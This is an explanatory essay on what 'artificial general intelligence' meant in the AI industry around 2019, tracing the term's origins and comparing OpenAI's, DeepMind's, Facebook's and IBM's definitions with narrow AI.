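# What "artificial general intelligence" meant in the AI industry in 2019, and how it differed from narrow AI

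## Where the term came from and who was using it in 2019

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do a very wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which is built or trained for one task, or one kind of task, and has no ability outside it. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) illustrates the difference with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not have beaten him at anything else, except perhaps multiplication.

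For most of its history, the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) was used mainly by a small group of researchers at the edge of the AI field. It reached the business news in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, a San Francisco organisation whose stated mission was to build AGI. People used the term to mean different things that year, and some of the confusion predated companies like OpenAI.

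### How AI systems learned

Most of the systems that raised hopes of AGI in the 2010s were neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each unit weights its inputs, adds them up and passes on the result. The network's parameters are the adjustable numbers, often many millions, that set how strongly each unit responds to each input. Training means repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error in its output and changing the parameters slightly to reduce that error. In reinforcement learning, the system has no worked examples to copy. It takes actions, often in a game or simulation, receives a reward signal when they turn out well, and adjusts its parameters to earn more reward.

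The successful systems of the period relied heavily on examples labelled by humans, according to a panel that Stanford University convened in 2021 (AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*). An image recogniser might need thousands or even millions of labelled photos and still be unable to handle a different task such as language, according to TechTarget's *How far are we from artificial general intelligence?* A prominent example was AlphaGo, built by the London laboratory DeepMind. It combined labelled examples, reinforcement learning and a search through possible moves, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five.

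### The founding aim, and Searle's two kinds of AI

The AI field began with general intelligence as its goal but had no separate term for it. In August 1955, four researchers proposed a two-month, ten-person study at Dartmouth College for the following summer. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" if someone could describe that feature precisely enough. They wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that the proposal neither explains what human intelligence is nor argues that a machine could have it, and that other researchers adopted the phrase "artificial intelligence" within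 months without defining it.

In the proposal, McCarthy and colleagues thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of the computers they had, more than any lack of computing capacity. In 2019, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was relying on greater computing capacity. He expected much larger neural networks to make AGI possible, according to coverage of the Microsoft deal in The Next Platform, a trade publication on large-scale computing, and he was confident that AI hardware would keep improving about eightfold a year.

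The computer scientist Pei Wang writes in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction he still updates, that mainstream AI drifted toward special-purpose solutions for particular domains during the 1970s and 1980s, partly because general intelligence turned out to be hard. The Stanford panel dates the split between narrow and general goals to "the dawn of the field", which seems too early. The Dartmouth proposal treats topics such as language, networks of artificial neurons and self-improvement as parts of one project.

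In 1980 the philosopher John Searle introduced a pair of terms that people still confuse with general and narrow AI. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, he used "weak AI" for the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and understands things. Searle had no objection to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits locked in a room. People pass him Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols purely by shape. By following the rules he hands back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer does only what the man does, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Critics at Berkeley replied that the man is just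 one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

Searle's dispute with partisans of strong AI has little to do with how many things a machine can do. His main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a customer who stormed out over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. The program was narrow by any later standard, yet according to Searle, partisans of strong AI claimed it had real understanding. Equally, a machine could do every job in the economy without settling whether it understood anything. Even so, people mixed Searle's meaning of "strong AI" with general ability, and The Next Platform wrote in 2019 that AGI was "sometimes known as 'strong AI'".

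### Two coinages

The earliest known definition of AGI comes from *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for technology of building things molecule by molecule. He worried that this technology, advanced AI, or the two together would let rival states build up weapons so fast that waiting would be too dangerous for any of them. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

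Gubrud was interested in computers that could replace people, because he thought that people, more than materials or machines, limited how fast a country could arm. People get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. A computer that could run a mine or plan a battle would remove that limit, and its owners could copy it without schooling each copy for twenty years. Such a system did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, so Searle's question did not matter to his argument.

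METR's *AGI*, an overview by an organisation that evaluates AI models, places Gubrud's wording next to that of OpenAI's 2018 Charter. Both define AGI by the human work it would take over, which the Charter describes as "most economically valuable work". The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the people who popularised the term had not read Gubrud.

Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. The working title was "Real AI". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only a few years later.

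*Origin of the Term AGI* (2019), a blog post, relays a different account from the developer Peter Voss. He recalled choosing the term together with Goertzel and Legg, at a time when they could find only about a dozen other researchers with the same aim. Both accounts may be partly true, since Voss could well have been among the friends on the email. Goertzel's deserves more weight on who coined the term, because it is first-hand and credits someone else. Sources also disagree on the book's date: Goertzel gives 2005, Wang 2006, and both Voss and IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* 2007.

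Goertzel never much liked the phrase. He complained that "artificial" suggests a mere tool, that no real intelligence is ever totally general, and that nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics. Its advantage was its link to "AI" and to the "general intelligence" that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He had also considered "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing, but rejected it, partly because Searle had already given it another meaning. It also seemed needlessly insulting to call existing systems "weak" when one of them, Deep Blue, played chess so well.

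Kurzweil had avoided the insult by pairing "strong AI" with "narrow AI". Goertzel thought the two terms were a poor match, but the word "narrow" stuck. No single document marks when "narrow AI" became the standard opposite of AGI. Goertzel's circle had both terms in the first half of the 2000s. In an interview with MIRI, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel used the contrast in passing while explaining that he had dropped the title "Real AI" because narrow AI is real AI too. By 2017, researchers counting AGI projects could use the contrast without defending it. In 2019, the trade press still introduced "narrow AI" as something people "sometimes" called the AI of the day.

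### A small field

Once the group had a book and a name, it set out to establish a research field. About 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006, by Wang's account. The group started a yearly conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009 because mainstream AI did not share its outlook. In the opening chapter of the workshop's proceedings, Wang and Goertzel answered common objections, including that general intelligence does not exist, that it was too early to work on AGI, and that AGI was nothing but hype.

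The researchers agreed that intelligence is one many-sided whole that should work across domains, but they did not agree on a definition. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that an AGI need not be able to do everything. They wanted a system that "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". Under that description, a newly built AGI might know almost nothing, as long as it could learn. A definition based on economic output, like the Charter's, would not count such a system as an AGI until it had learned to do the work.

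Goertzel still leads the AGI Society, which runs the conference, according to Shapira's introduction of him in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. In September 2026 the society responded to two claims about AGI in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said much the same of his company's newest model. The society pointed out that neither man had specified a definition or a test.

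### The companies of 2019

The term became more prominent because of technical success and then money. Neural networks improved quickly from 2012, and Wang records that several large companies began to label their results as steps towards AGI. DeepMind had the most direct tie to the old community, through its co-founder Legg. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, for $525 million according to The Next Platform, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, was spending a few hundred million dollars a year on it. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, has described the plan in two steps: "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." He repeated it to a Mint reporter for *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* in October 2026.

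OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, with $1 billion committed by backers including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services. Microsoft's investment matched that sum. The Next Platform reported that almost all of OpenAI's research aimed at AGI. Microsoft's own work in the area was less prominent. Its best-known effort was Project Malmo, which researched systems that teach themselves in complex environments. Facebook had a project called CommAI. IBM was an exception because it sold narrow systems, most famously under the name Watson, and talked of "broad" AI as a middle stage between narrow and general AI. Wang leaves Watson and AlphaGo off his list of AGI projects because they are not clearly oriented to AGI.

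Critics explain the companies' interest less charitably. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* argues that "AGI" took over the awe that "AI" inspired before marketing overused the term. This doesn't explain the coinage, because Goertzel wanted a less provocative title for an academic book, and there was hardly anyone to market it to. It fits the corporate adoption of the 2010s better, though it is hard to separate from the simpler explanation that neural networks had started to work and some founders, including Hassabis, had wanted general intelligence all along.

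Even so, not everyone in the field had adopted the term. In 2021, the Stanford panel still described AGI as a label that "some in the field" had given to the pursuit of more general systems.

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt at a full list of AGI projects. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published the survey, gives the result as 45 projects in 30 countries. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, an academic effort based in Lausanne. Most of the others were small or medium-sized. Journalists repeated the figure in 2019, although Baum had called it a lower bound. He had searched mainly through technical surveys, the AGI journal and conference proceedings, and the web, a method that favours projects close to the AGI community. When Fitzgerald and colleagues added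 a database of start-ups, a code-sharing site and tips from readers, they found 70 projects in 36 countries that had been active in 2017, and 72 in 37 countries for 2020. The 2020 list includes Microsoft and Facebook but not IBM.

The count also depends on how Fitzgerald and colleagues define AGI. They define it by breadth, so a system can be general without being especially capable. They also include simulations of biological brains, which is why a neuroscience programme appears alongside OpenAI among the largest projects. In 2020 they listed separately, outside the 72, many projects that announced a focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it.

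## What companies said AGI was

Most companies that used the term "AGI" in 2018 and 2019 never published a definition. OpenAI was the exception. Between April 2018 and July 2019, its leaders described AGI to different audiences in at least five ways, which were not quite consistent. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders and later its president, wrote or co-wrote three of these descriptions.

### OpenAI's versions

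OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the company has kept that wording since. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so readers needed the definition to know which technology its promises covered. One of those promises was to stop competing with another careful project if it came close to building AGI first. The definition does not specify which humans the systems must outperform, how to measure "most", or who decides when AGI has been achieved.

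A few months later Brockman testified before two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives. *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* repeated the Charter definition near the start and later gave a "working definition" that didn't mention autonomy. Under that definition, AGI meant systems advanced enough to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, including starting companies, making business deals and writing books. Brockman thought such systems could also help with international disputes, city planning, lawmaking and even running countries.

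Brockman also told Congress that people usually distinguish narrow from general AI by the number of tasks a system can do, but that they should also consider how hard the tasks are. He described a spectrum running from the systems of 2018 to AGI. He placed AGI beyond machines that could devise and run their own chemistry experiments, operate on patients more safely than surgeons, or direct thousands of self-driving cars and drones across a city. Yet he ended by calling AGI "more of an arbitrary marker" for a world with transformative AI.

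The wording changed again in March 2019, when Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, defined AGI in *The OpenAI Mission* as "automated systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The post appeared on the day OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, set up in particular to raise more capital. An automated system, such as a car wash, does its work without a person doing it by hand, while an autonomous one also decides how to proceed. Brockman and Sutskever did not explain the change. It may only have been plainer English for a blog, since they went on to imagine a computer that needed only "minimal human input". Read literally, though, the two definitions set different tests for AGI.

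In the same post, Brockman and Sutskever compared AGI to a "hyper-effective company". They wrote that companies already surpass what any individual can do, and cause great good or great damage depending on their goals. Their example was a network of computerised doctors that pools more clinical experience than any human doctor could have and offers cheap, accurate diagnosis to everyone. The Charter, by contrast, compares AGI only with "humans".

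OpenAI described AGI in grander terms in July 2019, when it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. The announcement, signed by Brockman, described a system "capable of mastering a field of study to the world-expert level", and of mastering more fields than any one human, like a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach (OpenAI, 2019). The definition no longer included autonomy or economic value, though the post later mentioned economic value as a benefit to share. OpenAI wrote that it wanted AGI to work with people on problems such as climate change and health care. Brockman contrasted this with the AI of 2019, which still took a lot of manual engineering for each well-defined task. OpenAI planned to cover its costs by licensing what he called "pre-AGI" technologies, which fell between the two.

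For the same occasion, Altman recorded a three-minute video with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who posted it on LinkedIn. *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I* (Kahn, 2020) quotes Altman describing AGI in the video as "broad A.I. systems that can do a lot of tasks at superhuman level". Altman added that computers able to "really think and learn" would be transformative. This is the loosest of OpenAI's definitions because "a lot of tasks" sets no minimum number, so a large enough collection of game-playing programs might come close to meeting it. The word "broad" is also ambiguous, since IBM was using "broad AI" at the time for the stage before AGI.

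Microsoft (2019) did not define AGI in the press release it issued on the day of the announcement. The release said that modern AI systems worked well on the specific problem they had trained on, but that the world's hardest problems would need "generalization and deep mastery of multiple AI technologies". OpenAI's Brockman wanted a machine that masters many fields of study, whereas Microsoft's phrase sounds more like a description of work done by engineers.

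### DeepMind, journalists and consultants

DeepMind had a mission but no definition of AGI. The first of Hassabis's two steps, "solve intelligence", included no test for success and no comparison with humans. Hassabis was more explicit in an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), where he said that DeepMind had been "an AGI company" from the beginning.

When Ford asked about the path to AGI, Hassabis began with learning abstract concepts and using them for transfer, which means applying knowledge from one domain in a new one. He said that he would not be terrible at a task he had never seen, because he would draw on what he knew from similar tasks, and that computers were bad at this. He also wanted new systems to understand language better and to manipulate symbols as older AI programs could. He never defined AGI, but the ability to pick up new tasks was close to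 the centre of what he wanted. His standard was the human brain, which he called the only example of general intelligence anyone has.

Hassabis used the word "general" mostly for algorithms. He told Ford that games were just a training domain and that the aim was to build "general algorithms" for real-world problems. Google DeepMind still describes AlphaZero and MuZero, the successors of AlphaGo, as "increasingly general". Generality in this sense comes in degrees, so a company can always report more of it, whereas the Charter definition sets a threshold, though a vague one.

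Journalists supplied the definitions that the companies left out. A New York Times story on the Microsoft deal, republished by The Irish Times as *How $1bn from Microsoft could help to mimic the brain*, explained AGI as "a machine that can do anything the human brain can do". This is much stricter than anything OpenAI wrote, because the Charter's definition uses "most" rather than "anything". Kahn, writing for Fortune, described a single piece of software able to learn almost any task at or above the human level, perhaps from one demonstration or just by reading. He imagined a company asking its AGI where to build a factory. The system would research suppliers, labour markets, land costs and taxes, write a report within minutes, and issue the work orders once management agreed. Ford's glossary defines AGI as "a true thinking machine", roughly a synonym for "strong AI", and gives HAL and C-3PO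 as examples. His book thus combines Searle's term with the economic idea of AGI.

Definitions also varied elsewhere in business. TechTarget's *Common sense AI approaches point to more general applications* collected several from around the same time. Josh Elliot, director of AI at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, described a fully autonomous machine that could perform human tasks and also had people's emotional qualities. Matt Jackson, of the consulting firm Insight, thought that a voice assistant with enough narrow abilities would be "effectively simulating general AI". Rob Clyde, who chaired the board of the professional association ISACA, believed that AlphaGo and Watson had already met some experts' definitions because the same AIs could do many different things. He was wrong about AlphaGo, which played only Go. The article offered no agreed definition against which readers could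 judge these three views.

### The definitions side by side

The table breaks the main versions into their parts. "Open" means that the wording does not settle the point.

| Source and date | Breadth | Level, and compared with whom | Autonomy | Physical work | Is economic value the test? | Must it learn new tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter, April 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Better than "humans" | High | Open, though "work" normally includes it | Yes | No |
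| Brockman, working definition for Congress, mid-2018 | The same, plus uses in government | Better than "humans" | Open | Probably, since robot surgery comes earlier on his spectrum | Yes | No |
| Brockman and Sutskever, March 2019 | Most economically valuable work | Better than "humans" | "Automated", with minimal human input | Open | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, Microsoft announcement, July 2019 | More fields than any one person | World expert | Open; works with people | Fields of study only | No | Unclear |
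| Altman to Nadella, July 2019, in Kahn | "A lot of tasks" | Superhuman | Open | Open | No | Suggested by "think and learn" |
| New York Times story in The Irish Times, July 2019 | Anything the brain can do | The human brain | Open | Open | No | Yes, because brains do |
| DeepMind's mission, with Hassabis's remarks to Ford, 2018 | "Everything else", once intelligence is solved | The human brain, by implication | Open | Open | No | Yes |
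| Fortune's description in Kahn, January 2020 | Almost any task | Human or superhuman | Perhaps acts on its own initiative | Open | No | Yes |

OpenAI's first three versions share the economic test, which has practical advantages. Economists already count jobs and wages, so "most economically valuable work" at least points towards something measurable, unlike "intelligence". The test also doesn't depend on what goes on inside the machine. The drawback is that the definition depends on the economy as well as the system, and the economy changes.

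The comparison with "humans" is vague. Outperforming humans at translation might mean doing better than a typical person, who cannot translate at all, better than a typical professional, or better than the best translator alive, and these achievements may lie years apart. The July 2019 post is the only one of OpenAI's texts that specifies the level, by naming the world expert. Its standard is also higher than any one human's ability, because no person has ever had world-expert command of physics, logic and composition together.

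The Charter's definition is least clear about physical work. Plumbing, nursing and construction are economically valuable, and nothing in the Charter excludes them. Brockman's testimony also suggests that AGI would include physical work, since he placed surgical machines and drone fleets before it. A year later, he described AGI in terms of fields of study. OpenAI needed very good robots if AGI had to include plumbing, but otherwise software alone could be enough.

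### One machine, several verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system that outperforms people at most paid desk work, from bookkeeping to drafting contracts, but cannot learn a new trade. It does well at everything it was trained to do, but it cannot take up a profession that its makers left out or that somebody invents later.

If desk work makes up a share *s* of all economically valuable work, and a system outperforms people on a share *p* of that desk work, the system meets the Charter definition's threshold when *s* × *p* is more than one half. If it beats people at 80 per cent of desk work, desk work has to make up more than 62.5 per cent of the total. If it beats them at only 60 per cent, desk work has to make up more than 83 per cent. Desk jobs tend to pay better than manual ones, so the system's share of all work is larger if measured in wages than in hours. The definition also requires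 a system to be "highly autonomous", which hardly describes one that needs a supervisor for every assignment, even if each piece of work is excellent.

The machine's inability to learn does not disqualify it here at first, but it could later. If employers give desk work to the machine, the price of that work will probably fall and people will move into other work, some of it new. The machine would then outperform people at a shrinking share of valuable work, and it could stop being an AGI without changing.

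Brockman and Sutskever's wording leads to the same calculation but requires less autonomy. Brockman's version for Congress is harder to meet than it seems, because he counted starting companies as part of the work. Founders constantly run into things nobody has taught them, so a machine that couldn't learn anything new would probably be a poor founder.

The July 2019 wording has two requirements. The system might fail the first, level of skill, because beating ordinary bookkeepers does not make it a world expert. If it passes, the result depends on what "capable of mastering a field" means. The machine could qualify if the phrase describes a system that has already mastered the field, but it fails if the phrase describes one that can acquire that mastery. I think most readers would take it the second way, but OpenAI never had to choose. Altman's version has the same split between having skills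 and acquiring them, since the machine passes easily on "a lot of tasks" and does badly on "think and learn".

The machine fails the New York Times version because a human brain can learn a trade and the machine cannot. It also fails Fortune's definition, which is entirely about learning, and Wang and Goertzel's older one, which rests on the potential to learn. Hassabis would presumably have said that it lacked transfer. OpenAI could therefore have declared that it had built the central technology of its mission, while DeepMind, with the same machine, still regarded the main problem as unsolved.

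### Facebook refuses the word

Facebook ran one of the large industrial AI laboratories, and its leaders disliked the term. Kahn (2020), in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*, quotes Jérôme Pesenti, the company's head of AI, as saying "I don't believe in AGI." Pesenti thought it "a bad term" and preferred to talk about specific goals for learning, such as software that transfers skills between tasks or learns from less data. These goals are much the same as some of Hassabis's milestones, which suggests the two laboratories disagreed more about what to call the work than about what to work on.

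Pesenti had given his reasons a month earlier, in an interview for WIRED with Knight (2019). Some people, he said, use AGI to mean human intelligence, which is "a bit disingenuous" because human intelligence is not very general. Others associate it with the singularity, the idea that a machine able to improve itself would keep improving. He saw no real model for that, since humans can't make themselves more intelligent. His objection to the singularity doesn't apply to OpenAI's definitions, none of which includes self-improvement, but it does apply to Ford's glossary, which moves within two paragraphs from AGI to machines that design smarter versions of themselves.

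Yet Pesenti told Knight that his laboratory's objective was "to match human intelligence". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, had founded the laboratory with that aim. *Artificial general intelligence is a Rorschach Test*, a report on a public discussion at the 2019 World Science Festival in New York, describes LeCun as hating the phrase but being optimistic that "we will reach it in a few decades". Kasparov, who was also on the panel, called AGI "fake news" because even the best game-playing machines worked in closed systems. The report's title refers to the way everyone could see in AGI whatever they liked.

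LeCun made his full argument in August 2019 on Lex Fridman's podcast, in the episode *Yann LeCun*. Fridman pressed him on why human intelligence feels general if it is not, and LeCun answered with a thought experiment. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, and if each is treated as either on or off, together they carry a million bits. LeCun imagined cutting the nerve and inserting a device that shuffles the fibres in a fixed random order. All the information would still arrive, but he was sure that a brain wired this way, even from infancy, would never learn to see as well as a normal one. Cells in the visual part of the brain connect mainly to their neighbours, which suits a world where nearby things belong together, but the shuffle would send neighbouring points in a scene to cells far apart.

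LeCun then counted the possible pattern recognisers, where a recogniser gives a yes or no to each combination of on-off inputs. Two inputs have 4 combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible recognisers. Five inputs have 32 combinations and more than four billion possible recognisers. For *n* inputs the number is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and here *n* is a million. The brain can compute only a tiny fraction of these recognisers. LeCun concluded that "we are ridiculously specialized", and that we don't notice because we cannot imagine the tasks we can't comprehend.

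The thought experiment is a stronger argument than the count. A simple neural network in which every unit connects to every input would learn shuffled pictures as easily as normal ones, so the brain does lack an ability that another learner could have. By the standard of the count, however, no physical object could be general. A machine with *N* bits of adjustable memory has at most 2ᴺ settings, so it can compute at most 2ᴺ recognisers. To compute every possible recogniser, it would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ bits, a number with 301,030 digits. Goertzel had conceded this point when he complained that no real intelligence is totally general.

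The companies did not need total generality either. Fridman suggested that people are general with respect to everything they can imagine, which LeCun had more or less granted. That is enough for a definition based on economically valuable work, because nobody pays for work that no one can imagine. LeCun's argument is a good reason to dislike the name, but not a reason to think that OpenAI's machine was impossible, and he did not think so himself. He offered Fridman "human level" as a replacement, which avoids the word "general" but is just as hard to define.

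LeCun has held this position ever since. In a later talk at MIT, according to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he said that there is no such thing as AGI, but also that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in every domain where humans are intelligent. The post notes that such machines would meet most people's definition of AGI. In February 2025, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he told an audience in Paris that Meta, formerly Facebook, used the name "Advanced Machine Intelligence" instead of AGI.

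### Hinton refuses the goal

Geoffrey Hinton had a different objection. He worked at Google and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Asked about the race to AGI, he said it was "too big a problem", according to The Irish Times, and that he would rather work on something where you can figure out how you might solve it. He also asked why anyone needed AGI.

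Nadella made the opposite case in the same article, though he was not answering Hinton. He compared AGI with quantum computing, another long and uncertain project at Microsoft, and said that companies need "these high-ambition North Stars". Such a goal is useful whether or not anybody reaches it. Nadella spoke of a tight feedback loop between the pursuit of AGI and Microsoft's core business, which he described as building the world's computer. The definition of AGI hardly mattered for his purposes, because OpenAI would need enormous machines, and Microsoft would learn to build them and could rent them to other customers.

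This answers Hinton only in part, because he was talking about how a scientist should choose a problem, while Nadella was talking about how a company should choose a direction. A problem they can see no way to start on is a bad choice for most scientists, but it could still be a good direction for a company, so both men could be right. Nadella's argument does raise the suspicion that any sufficiently distant and exciting goal would have worked as well.

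### The charge of marketing

Several people voiced that suspicion to Kahn. David Smith, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said the race was about "enhancing the perception of being a technology leader". Kahn added that this perception helps sell cloud computing and recruit engineers. Chris Nicholson, who ran an AI company called Pathmind, called the purchase of DeepMind the best marketing spend Google ever made. The New York Times reporter also described the Microsoft deal as partly promotion, because OpenAI had to attract leading researchers in a tight market and Microsoft was competing with Google and Amazon for cloud customers.

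Zachary Lipton, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, made the strongest criticism. He accused OpenAI of doing research much like everybody else's while using "aggressive press manipulation" to raise money. He thought the company had to keep up the illusion that something world-historic was happening and that it was at the centre. OpenAI faced a similar accusation in 2019 over GPT-2, a language model that could continue a few human-written sentences for several coherent paragraphs. The company told journalists that it was holding back the most powerful version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, and a number of computer scientists accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity. Nine months later OpenAI released the full model, saying that it had seen little evidence of people abusing the weaker versions.

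OpenAI's spokesperson, Ashley Pilipiszyn, denied that the company engaged in manipulative marketing and asked people to judge it "by the impact of our work" and not by what anybody said. This doesn't fully answer Lipton, whose complaint was about what OpenAI said, but it is a fair answer to the claim that there was no substance behind the talk. The GPT-2 episode is also weaker evidence than it seems, because either a sincerely cautious company or one looking for headlines would release a model in stages and then find little abuse.

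Josh Tenenbaum, who studies human and machine cognition at MIT, believed in the goal of AGI but thought it was very far away. He accepted that many researchers at DeepMind, Google Brain (Google's other AI laboratory) and OpenAI really wanted AGI. But he thought the companies behind them, Alphabet and Microsoft, cared mostly about better tools for building narrow systems, such as programs that spot credit card fraud or parse legal documents.

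The companies' results support him. Google Brain's algorithms had improved search, translation and maps. DeepMind said in 2016 that it had helped Google cut the cooling bill of its data centres by 40 per cent, and its research was later used to generate the voice of Google's digital assistant. These products are all narrow AI, but they don't prove what the executives wanted, since a company that truly hoped for AGI would still sell the narrow products it developed along the way.

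Hassabis's account of DeepMind's early years weighs against the idea that AGI was a fundraising word from the start. He told Ford that the label made it harder to raise money in 2009 and 2010, because AI was out of fashion after thirty years of failed promises and venture capitalists could not judge whether his plan was sensible or crazy. By 2019 the term was attached to a billion dollars, so it had become useful for raising money even if the founders' intentions had not changed. OpenAI openly connected AGI with the need for capital. Its Charter mentions a need to "marshal substantial resources", and Brockman and Sutskever published their definition in a post that explained a structure for raising capital and ended by saying that they were hiring.

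Pesenti's remark to Knight that people were using the term "to pursue a certain agenda" should be discounted somewhat, since he worked for a competitor. Facebook's technology chief also judged the AI laboratory partly by what it contributed to products, so Pesenti, as its head, had less reason to talk about distant goals. On the other hand, he had earlier worked on Watson at IBM, where he told Knight there had been "a bit too much overhyping", which had not served the company well.

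TNW (2020) reported that others feared the whole field would enter another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fall, if AI failed to live up to the hype, particularly around AGI. No such winter came, and the companies went on to raise far larger sums, but the complaints about hype continued. Briefly's more recent *Is 'artificial general intelligence' an illusion?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic using the "quest" for AGI to attract investment and charm policymakers, and LeCun still arguing that people only think they are general.

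## Narrow systems, multi-domain systems and the gap between them

People who disagreed about AGI in 2019 mostly agreed that existing systems were narrow. But the most famous systems of that year were narrow for different reasons.

### What made a system narrow

Narrow AI, by its basic definition, has no ability outside its one kind of task. Gil and Green (2019), two IBM researchers, gave the usual account of how such a system gets its skill, writing in *The Future of Computing* that narrow AI "requires vast volumes of labeled data in order to learn single, specialized tasks". Engineers also usually had to do a lot of new work for each problem.

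*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) described the standard way to build narrow systems. Engineers collect correct examples of one task, train a system to imitate them, and test it on further examples from the same collection. Radford and his colleagues thought this had worked well for making "narrow experts", but that these systems were brittle and a slight change in the data or the task could make them perform badly.

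Testing a program on examples from the same collection as its training data tends to hide this weakness. David Cox, the IBM director of a joint laboratory with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave an example on the podcast Voices in AI. Programs that wrote captions for photographs did very well on pictures like those in their training data, but they might describe an aeroplane about to crash as an aeroplane on the tarmac, or a family fleeing a flooded beach as a family standing on a beach. Cox thought these programs had learned correlations between pictures and captions and had no deep understanding of either.

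Besides systems that needed large amounts of data, AI100 classed as narrow most methods that learn a short computer program from examples. People had to design a special programming language for each method, and the resulting programs did not carry over to other tasks.

Businesses were using one model to decide when to restock a shelf and another to look for bias in hiring. Sriram Raghavan, vice president of IBM Research AI, told Business Insider that a company with many such problems was unlikely to "spend six months and a few hundred million dollars" on each.

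Narrow systems could still be powerful. The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*, a page about the laboratory that Cox directed, defines narrow AI by superhuman speed at specific tasks, and its examples include chess, Go, voice assistance and language translation. The definition is vague about what counts as a specific task, since chess is one game with fixed rules, while translation covers every subject people write about. Costas Bekas, a researcher at IBM's Zurich laboratory, spoke in TechTarget's *IBM and AI* of "specific enough domains", which leaves open how specific is enough. It is usually more informative to ask what a system could do without further training.

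### IBM's three stages

IBM put a middle stage between narrow and general AI. Cox said on the podcast that the labels for the stages came from the Global Technology Outlook, a yearly exercise in which the company tries to work out what the future looks like. Dario Gil, then a vice president of IBM Research, presented them in the 2017 slide deck *AI Frontiers*.

| Stage | Tasks and domains | Other features | Gil's description |
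|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Single task, single domain | Superhuman accuracy and speed for certain tasks | Emerging |
| Broad AI | Multi-task, multi-domain | Works with several kinds of data, such as text and images; distributed; explainable | Disruptive and pervasive |
| General AI | Learning and reasoning across domains | Broad autonomy | Revolutionary, "2050 and beyond" |

Broad and general AI both cover more than one domain. A broad system might read X-rays and check contracts as separate tasks, while IBM's general AI would use the two skills together, for instance to judge whether a hospital had broken its contract by missing a fracture. It would also have more freedom of action. Cox described general AI as systems that can "decide what they want to do for themselves".

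The estimate of around 2050 for general AI deserves little weight. The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, which attributes it to "some scientists", calls it "little more than guesswork" and adds that others think general AI will never be possible.

IBM had commercial reasons to aim at the middle stage. Its customers were businesses with many separate problems, so one model that handled a range of tasks with much less data would remove the expense that Raghavan complained about. These businesses also had to justify their decisions. According to Business Insider, a bank that uses an algorithm to refuse a loan must be able to tell the customer why, which helps explain why "explainable" is on Gil's slide next to "multi-task". In an essay in insideHPC's *IBM Publishes Compendium of Ai Research Papers* (2018), Gil added secure, fair, auditable and scalable to the list of what broad AI should be. Gil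 and Green expected broad AI to need even more computing power than narrow AI, which suited IBM because it was designing special chips for the purpose.

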